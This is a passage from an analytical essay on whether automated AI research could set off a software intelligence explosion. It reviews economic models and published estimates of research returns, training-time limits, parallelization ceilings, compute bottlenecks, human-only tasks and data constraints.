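A loop could in principle shorten its own generation time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and therefore their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, and speed reaches infinity after four years. Ord doubts that generation times can keep falling like this, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum amount of time. If each turn of the loop doubled the quality of the software but could never take less than a month, growth would settle at a steady exponential rate, though still about 4,000-fold a year.

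Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Progress would accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, continue at a steady, much faster rate once that time could not get any shorter, and level off as the software approached its limits.

Even without steps, growth can keep accelerating forever and never reach a singularity. Ord's example is:

dA/dt = A × log A

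The growth rate of A is log A, which rises as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential. Log A increases at a rate equal to its own value, so it grows exponentially. A is therefore an exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date. Starting from 10, A is about 500 after one unit of time, about 25 million after two, and a 21-digit number after three.

This could happen if AI researchers learned from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. It would take a fairly exact balance, which Ord thinks duplicated work or harder problems could easily upset. Still, the example shows that accelerating growth need not lead to a singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, we could not conclude that it was heading for one, even though progress on that measure would clearly be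 accelerating.

### How long training delays a takeoff

The most obvious minimum time for today's models is the length of a large training run, about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the resulting delay in two ways.

The first is a simple argument about how many times software must double before software progress becomes twice as fast. In Jones's equation, this number is 1 ÷ (λ − β). It is about 2.6 with Chan and colleagues' values, while Forethought's rough best guess is 5, with anything from 2 to more than 10 possible. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company could achieve this by doubling training efficiency one extra time and using the gain to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. With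 Forethought's best guess, this raises the number of doublings from five to six, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it. The delay matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace of progress, two doublings would be needed with retraining. This conclusion also depends on a company being able to spread training over enough chips to finish sooner. If it can't, the delay could be much longer.

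Forethought's second method is a spreadsheet model in which AI suddenly takes over research. At that point, software quality is already doubling every month, but a training run still takes 100 days. In the main case, the pace of improvement doubles with every three doublings of software quality. Software quality then goes to infinity in about 5 months if improvements take effect immediately, or in about 16 months if the company has to keep retraining its AI. Shortening the first training run to 30 days cuts the 16 months to 10.

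The second method gives a much longer delay because companies haven't shortened their training runs in advance, whereas in the first they do so gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs get shorter before it starts. The main exception, which the calculations leave out, is progress that doesn't need a new model, such as better post-training or cheaper inference. Forethought describes the work as a rough note, and the figures depend heavily on the assumed starting point.

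How far training runs can shrink is also uncertain. Forethought is fairly optimistic in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), because better algorithms have repeatedly made both training and experiments more efficient. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. Both could be right, since training time could fall from three months to one week and stop there, which would still allow a very fast takeoff.

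### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation also assumes that adding enough researchers can make progress as fast as we like. This assumption did little harm when the researchers were people. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times faster, and a trillion times as many make it a million times faster.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues it is implausible that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit. For example, a robot factory will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many engineers it hires today. The engineers have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over, and some of these steps can't start until others finish, so beyond some number, additional engineers contribute nothing.

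Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling to the model, so that research counts only up to the amount researchers can usefully do at the same time. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology," Trammell's term for tools that divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents on a single project.

What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the original result holds, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model,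 an explosion on fixed inputs therefore requires both an r above 1 and a ceiling that rises fast enough.

Part of the ceiling comes from the experiments, because a training run consists largely of calculations that depend on earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or some other technical advance to finish each one sooner. This is also a reason to expect a minimum generation time.

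The other part comes from coordination, where AI has some clear advantages over people. New copies can start with everything existing ones know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of education. Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could therefore raise the ceiling a lot. But that increase would happen only once, and a fast-growing workforce might reach the new ceiling too.

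Like Salvaggio, Trammell worries that copies of one model think too much alike, and suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This problem may be temporary, because companies should eventually be able to train AIs that differ from one another more than people do. Individual AIs could also become better researchers, which would speed up progress even if there were no more of them. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks forecasts of its timing lack an important number.

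Researchers have barely begun to measure that number. Trammell proposes giving AI groups of different sizes the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and comparing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work, and the experiment could test whether better coordination tools raised that limit. Because every group would start from the same point, the results could separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

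## Estimates of returns to AI research from past data

Researchers estimate r, the returns to research effort, by dividing a technology's past growth rate by the growth rate of the research behind it. The best-known work of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb studied fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. They found that keeping progress at the same rate took substantially more research.

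An intelligence explosion is still possible if ideas get harder to find, because r can still be well above 1. Forethought estimates that r is about 7 for computer hardware, because the cost of computing power halved roughly seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though this estimate may be too high. Hardware didn't see runaway progress because better chips don't increase the number of chip designers. The same r could lead to runaway progress in AI, since better AI systems could multiply the number of AI researchers.

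The division is easy, but finding the right data is hard. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they didn't know how to count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that contributed to it. AI has the same problem. Today's language models, for example, depend on residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision.

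### Estimates for AI and other software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for several kinds of software. Dividing one growth rate by the other works well when both are steady but can mislead otherwise, so they also fitted statistical models that allow for random variation and sudden jumps. Their most detailed record came from the chess program Stockfish, which jumped in efficiency in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. For chess they found an r of about 0.8. The table gives their other results:

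| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and SAT solvers are the least like AI research. Erdil and colleagues also warn that measured research effort often predicts progress no better than assuming that effort has no effect. Research surely does have an effect, so the data are probably too sparse or cover the wrong research.

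Forethought started from the same estimates, so its figures are not independent evidence, and its adjustments to those estimates are all judgments. It first raised them for two reasons. Companies also improve models after pretraining and make them run faster, which might double r, and efficiency measures miss new abilities, which might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then halved both ends of the range, to 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power for their experiments, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not.

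Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the method to language models. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of software progress. Their central estimates of returns for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models.

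Language models have the highest estimate and the only interval entirely above 1. But Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each subfield, not yearly data, so their starting assumptions affect the results. They hope the ratio λ/β is still roughly right, but say the data can't determine λ and β separately. The calculation by Chan and colleagues in which progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months depends on both values, so it is less certain than the claim that r is above 1.

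Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency tripled. The natural logarithms of these figures are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Compute took about two thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two thirds of the weight:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

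Using a different measure of effort thus lowers the estimate of r for language models from about 1.9 to just below 1. The lower figure could be too low, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise r. But many academic ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models, in which case leaving universities out introduces little error.

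### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI software has improved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed hundreds of past models and estimated that pretraining became about three times as efficient each year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a 3.5-fold yearly gain for the whole development process, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates a tenfold gain. The research behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) implies a doubling every 4.5 months, or about sixfold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for a yearly gain of about 2.1-fold.

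These differences have a large effect on r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort at the leading companies has roughly tripled each year. If we use that figure throughout, we get:

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
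| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| ECI research | Training, judged by benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI | Whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Estimates for pretraining leave out the training that taught models to reason at length before answering. By one estimate, that change was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, though it also made models more expensive to run.

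The estimates also depend on compute figures that outsiders often have to guess. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they measure how much models improved, subtract what the growth in compute should have contributed, and credit algorithms with the rest. If a company used twice as much compute as they think, they wrongly credit algorithms with the effect of the extra compute. Public information on training compute has been especially poor since 2024, the period that matters most for the higher estimates.

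None of these estimates directly measures how much less compute models now need to run, although this determines how many AI researchers could run on a given set of chips. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware. We don't know whether r for running models is similar to r for training them.

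### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate implies that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues undid improvements to a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. With all of them, the model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind of network they used for comparison.

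The researchers found a much larger gain when they trained two designs at a range of sizes: the transformer, which today's language models use, and the LSTM, the leading design for language before it. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a stricter one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to typical training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, also mainly at large scale. Improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed a factor of only 2.6.

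Together these gains come to about 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the total. For someone training very small models, progress since 2012 might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

Past estimates of r may therefore credit software with gains that growing compute made possible. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

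capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, has no effect until the company gets more compute. An AI workforce on a fixed set of chips could keep inventing better algorithms and get almost no benefit from them.

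The measured rate of progress depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. If each new model gets more training compute than the last, the advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, which amounts to no progress by that comparison.

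These results are uncertain mainly because the experiments were small. The largest model had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the estimate of how quickly the gap widens would become a large one when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have performed better. The study stops at 2023 and doesn't cover newer reasoning methods, which may or may not depend on scale in the same way.

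Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favored large scales, but suggest that researchers looked for methods that work at large scales because compute was growing. A company expecting several times more compute next year has little reason to look for methods that get more out of this year's supply. It also can't test methods that need more compute than it has. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent.

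This is a reasonable reply, but we have no good estimate of how quickly that search would produce results. Forethought gives a reason for doubt, which is that each increase in compute may have let researchers make the easy discoveries at a new scale. With fixed compute, they would have to keep searching at the same scale after making those discoveries. Still, a company that froze its compute today would keep its present data centers and lose only the gains that need an even larger scale.

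### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also use past data to estimate whether AI is already improving fast enough to sustain its own acceleration. The loop has three links. Research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the strengths of the three links must multiply to more than 1:

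r × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) × (growth in research effort per ECI point) > 1

They set r to 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From past models, they estimate that capability rises by 6.5 ECI points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The threshold for the remaining link is then:

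1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

One more ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which at that rate roughly doubles research effort. If r is 1, this is just enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency in the same time.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up at the start, and use a later survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold one:

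ln 4 ÷ 16 = 1.39 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

That is about 9% per point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. However, each number in the calculation is open to question.

If we replace threefold progress in algorithms with Epoch AI's figure of tenfold, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

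The figure of 6.5 depends on the assumption that better algorithms are as useful as more compute, which Gundlach and colleagues question. If algorithmic gains on fixed chips raised capability only half as much as equivalent gains in compute, the threshold would be 31%.

The fourfold speed-up is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. A twofold speed-up would give only about 4% per point. Even an accurate figure for engineers' work would overstate the increase in research effort, because experiments need compute as well as labor. The survey was also released with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't quite match the 16-point gap.

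The 9% is also an average, and the latest points have probably added more than the earlier ones. Suppose AI doubled research productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each point to be rising, so their result does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

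They also suggest a way to estimate this link without a survey. Older data on the trade-off between better models and more computing time imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Reaching the 15% threshold would require a share of about half at the upper figure, while even spending everything on running AI would fall just short at the lower one. Companies don't publish how much of their research spending goes on running AI, and the trade-off may have changed since 2023.

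The ECI may also be the wrong measure of capability, because it covers many kinds of task, whereas the loop depends on the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. A company could train its models specifically for AI research and gain a lot of research effort with little change in the ECI.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because a computer can quickly check whether a training program runs faster or a proof is correct, while other work often lacks such feedback or good training data. A narrow acceleration could still broaden, for example if AI researchers discovered a method that lets models learn new tasks from very few examples, which would help with almost every kind of work.

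### Fixed compute and AI researchers

Compute and staff grew together over the period these estimates cover, so the data fit very different explanations of the progress. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, if researchers alone produced the gains, r is 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.3, and AI researchers could sustain an acceleration on fixed chips. If researchers and compute each contributed in proportion to their cost, only a third of the effect remains once compute stops growing, and r falls to about 0.3. The same adjustment brings all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. If progress requires growth in both researchers and compute, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could not keep it accelerating on fixed chips.

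Past data also provide little evidence about what happens when researchers become more intelligent as well as more numerous. If extra intelligence is especially valuable in research, existing estimates of r are too low. But if we also measured the results of research by AI's intelligence instead of its efficiency, progress would probably look slower, which would lower r. Economists developed Jones's equation for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply the research workforce many times within a few years.

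Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make, which would separate the effect of compute from that of labor. Checking whether the researchers' discoveries also work in the largest models would still require a full-size training run, which very few organizations can afford.

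## Compute and human-only tasks as bottlenecks

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If AI took over the thinking, better software would increase the number of researchers but not the number of chips. Millions of automated researchers might then spend most of their time waiting for the computers that a few thousand people share today.

The compute bottleneck is the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion, and it could hold even if r, the returns to research effort, were well above 1. Once the AI researchers were using the available chips as well as possible, adding more researchers would achieve nothing. New ideas would keep getting harder to find, and each would take more experiments than the last, so progress would slow down.

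### How much extra labor can achieve

Economists often describe such limits with a constant-elasticity production function. If the two inputs have equal weight, it is:

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labor, human or AI, both scaled so that today's amounts equal 1. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. If ρ is below 0, σ is below 1, and the scarcer input limits the result.

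Suppose that K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, so research effort can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). At a ρ of −0.4, for example, the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The table shows how many times research effort rises with different amounts of labor:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
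| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, reports that economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI had illustrated the objection with a figure of about −0.4, from American manufacturing. If that figure applied to AI research, and progress were proportional to research effort, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than six times faster, and that pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find.

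### Estimates from AI companies

A figure from factories may tell us little about AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of AI companies. They first worked out what a software intelligence explosion would require once AI could fully replace human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, just as it must when compute plays no part.
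- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share of research must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill used this case when they cut their estimates of r by two thirds.
- If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough. Ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved, and then human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If compute became ten times cheaper and σ were 1, a company would use ten times as much compute per employee, and the split of its research budget between compute and wages would stay the same. If σ were 2, it would use a hundred times as much compute per employee, and if σ were 0.5, only about three times as much. Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

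This comparison gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As chips got cheaper, companies bought so much more compute per employee that compute's share of their research budgets rose, which suggests that compute and labor are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. They assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to a company's largest models, so each one takes more compute as the models grow. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages even though chips became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if labor couldn't replace experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without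 extra experiments.

Both estimates depend on rough data. Whitfill and Wu based their research compute figures on one news report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. They acknowledge that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much. Their headcounts also include staff who did no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

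The contrast survived most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. Using only DeepMind, which had the best wage data, gave estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. But when they counted better algorithms as a further cut in the price of compute, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, although it is below 1. The drop below 1 might still matter little in practice. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at roughly 300 times today's research effort, and a millionfold increase in labor would raise effort about 75 times. Under those conditions, an explosion could go a long way before it had to stop.

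### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Whether compute is a bottleneck depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, though it works on larger models.

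On the other side, a Forethought note points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms kept improving quickly. A reader of the note replied that each company could have kept running as many near-frontier experiments as before. A company that raises its spending on each model a hundredfold can still use half its training compute for 500 experiments, each a thousandth of full size. Davidson thinks training runs also grew faster than each company's own compute, but isn't confident.

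Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ, so an r above 1 is again enough for an explosion.

This reply holds only if better software makes experiments more efficient as quickly as it makes AI researchers more efficient to run. That may not happen, because most experiments involve training models, while AI researchers use inference compute. The reply also fails if a company uses its better algorithms to build more capable models and then needs experiments at that scale. The company could avoid this for a while by steadily reducing the compute needed for models of the same capability, which would give it a much larger AI workforce before it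 had a more intelligent one.

### How AI research differs from a factory

Forethought gives several other reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than the economic estimates imply. Those estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also tend to cover short periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff has people standing idle at first, but its managers can reorganize the work over time. AI researchers might be able to reorganize theirs within days or weeks.

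The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them more capable. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would make progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. More capable researchers could design more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and find improvements that need little compute, such as better tools for existing models. An intelligence explosion needs only one such route that isn't limited by a lack of chips.

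Based on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labor could do, Davidson thinks it implausible that the maximum speed-up is below tenfold and rather unlikely that it is below thirtyfold. These estimates put ρ between −0.2 and 0, a range in which the note treats bottlenecks as minor until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to understate the bottlenecks, because with 1,000 times the labor, research effort rises 32-fold if ρ is 0 but only tenfold if it is −0.2.

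Forethought tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Epoch AI expects strong bottlenecks but still gives a similar outcome about a 15% chance, so the two disagree less about the odds than their arguments might suggest.

### Whether compute and labor are in balance today

The ceilings in the table also depend on the starting point. Setting both inputs to 1 assumes that compute and labor happen to be in balance now. In the comments on a forum copy of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one reader imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks at a tenth of the usual speed. If we set that person's labor to 1 and ρ to −0.4, the equation implies that adding billions of brilliant colleagues would make progress less than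 six times faster. Today's companies surely make progress more than six times faster than that lone researcher would.

The reader added that compute for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while research labor had grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If compute and labor were poor substitutes, labor should have become so scarce relative to compute that extra compute was nearly useless, yet companies keep buying it.

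Davidson replied that companies pay very high salaries while their researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be a hard limit today. He agreed that the history is evidence against a strong bottleneck in raw compute. That evidence is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, since their number has not grown nearly as much as raw compute.

Another of the reader's examples also challenges the version based on near-frontier experiments. Suppose a company had OpenAI's chips, but its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one. It would probably make much slower progress. It would be a strange coincidence if better researchers helped a great deal up to the level of OpenAI's current staff and hardly at all beyond it. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against that version, though not a decisive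 one. It is a good reason to doubt that the ceiling is two or three times today's pace, but we can't infer from it whether the real ceiling is 30 times or 3,000 times.

### Tasks that only people can do

These calculations assume that AI can do all the thinking. Until it can, the remaining human work is also a bottleneck. If AI wrote all the code instantly but people still had to choose the experiments, research could go no faster than people could choose them.

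*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as many tasks that all contribute to the result, with fixed numbers of people and chips. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks. Jones's equation doesn't separate capability from efficiency, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

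Two limits follow from the model:

research effort ≤ human labor + AI labor

research effort ≤ human labor ÷ (human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from a model of AI's effect on the wider economy, which makes the exponent about 2.6. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labor raises research effort only about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit rises to about 370-fold. But if the chips supply only as much AI labor as the human staff provide, research effort can at most double, however many tasks AI can do.

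A software intelligence explosion therefore requires capability and efficiency both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

The efficiency returns are the value of r for running models rather than training them. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the natural logarithms of these growth rates is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.07, which is barely above the threshold.

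The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the prices of open models, which suggests that algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on a graduate-level science test by a factor of 3.2 a year. That estimate alone would put the efficiency returns at about 1.4. Another estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that improvements independent of scale came to only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. Used alone, their finding would put the returns at about 0.1.

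Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Using 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits software with 46% of that growth. This gives capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

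This estimate is uncertain because it depends on how common long tasks are, and only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours. If we also fit the curve to tasks of one to four hours, the capability returns fall to about 1.4. The estimate is also uncertain because METR's tasks are narrow, and it's hard to say how long it takes to choose a good research direction.

To allow for such doubts, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from ranges based on published evidence:

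| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

Both conditions held in 49% of draws, producing an explosion. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the chosen ranges. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

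The conditions describe the long run, so progress could still speed up for a while if one of them failed. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which would probably make an explosion less likely. Two other omissions have the opposite effect. If AI chose research directions better than any human, the model would count it only as more efficient, although its choices might transform the whole field. The model also assumes that AI never takes over every task. If it did, only the efficiency condition would remain, but that condition fails in 44% of draws, so full automation alone would not guarantee an explosion.

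### Shortages of data

Models also need data to learn from. Epoch AI suspects that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the recent progress in software. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which seems too large a gain to come from the fairly modest differences in their designs. OpenAI and Anthropic have been spending billions of dollars on data, including the practice problems they use in post-training.

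Some gains from data can't by themselves produce models more capable than the best existing ones. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Somebody has to build the larger model first, so distillation could give a company many more automated researchers, but none better than the best it already had.

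Ho and Whitfill think a software intelligence explosion may be less likely if most software progress comes from better data. However, AI could improve the data by filtering it, checking answers and inventing more varied problems. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data. If so, data need not become a bottleneck.

Experience in the physical world is harder to produce inside a data center. In the forum discussion of Davidson's note, a reader said that AI could easily practice writing fast code but would not learn chemistry by playing with chips. Davidson answered that the software loop needs experience only of AI research. He added that if an advance took 1,000 experiments, a human expert might see ten of them, while AI systems doing the research could learn from all of them. The reader replied that knowledge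 of which experiments are worth running goes out of date quickly, so AI would need a steady supply of new results from the frontier.

In AI research, a shortage of data may therefore amount to a shortage of experiments. AGI also needs experience of other kinds of work, and a shortage of that data is a separate problem.

### What could separate these views

Two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* conclude in a piece for METR (2026) that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of these bottlenecks, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better evidence would have to come from both experiments and the companies' own records.

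Besides their experiment with random compute budgets, Ho and Whitfill propose testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, the estimate of σ based on raw compute is the better guide, and a fixed stock of chips might not matter much for some time. Otherwise, the estimate based on near-frontier experiments is more accurate. Training models on old and new data with the same algorithms would show how much progress comes from data.

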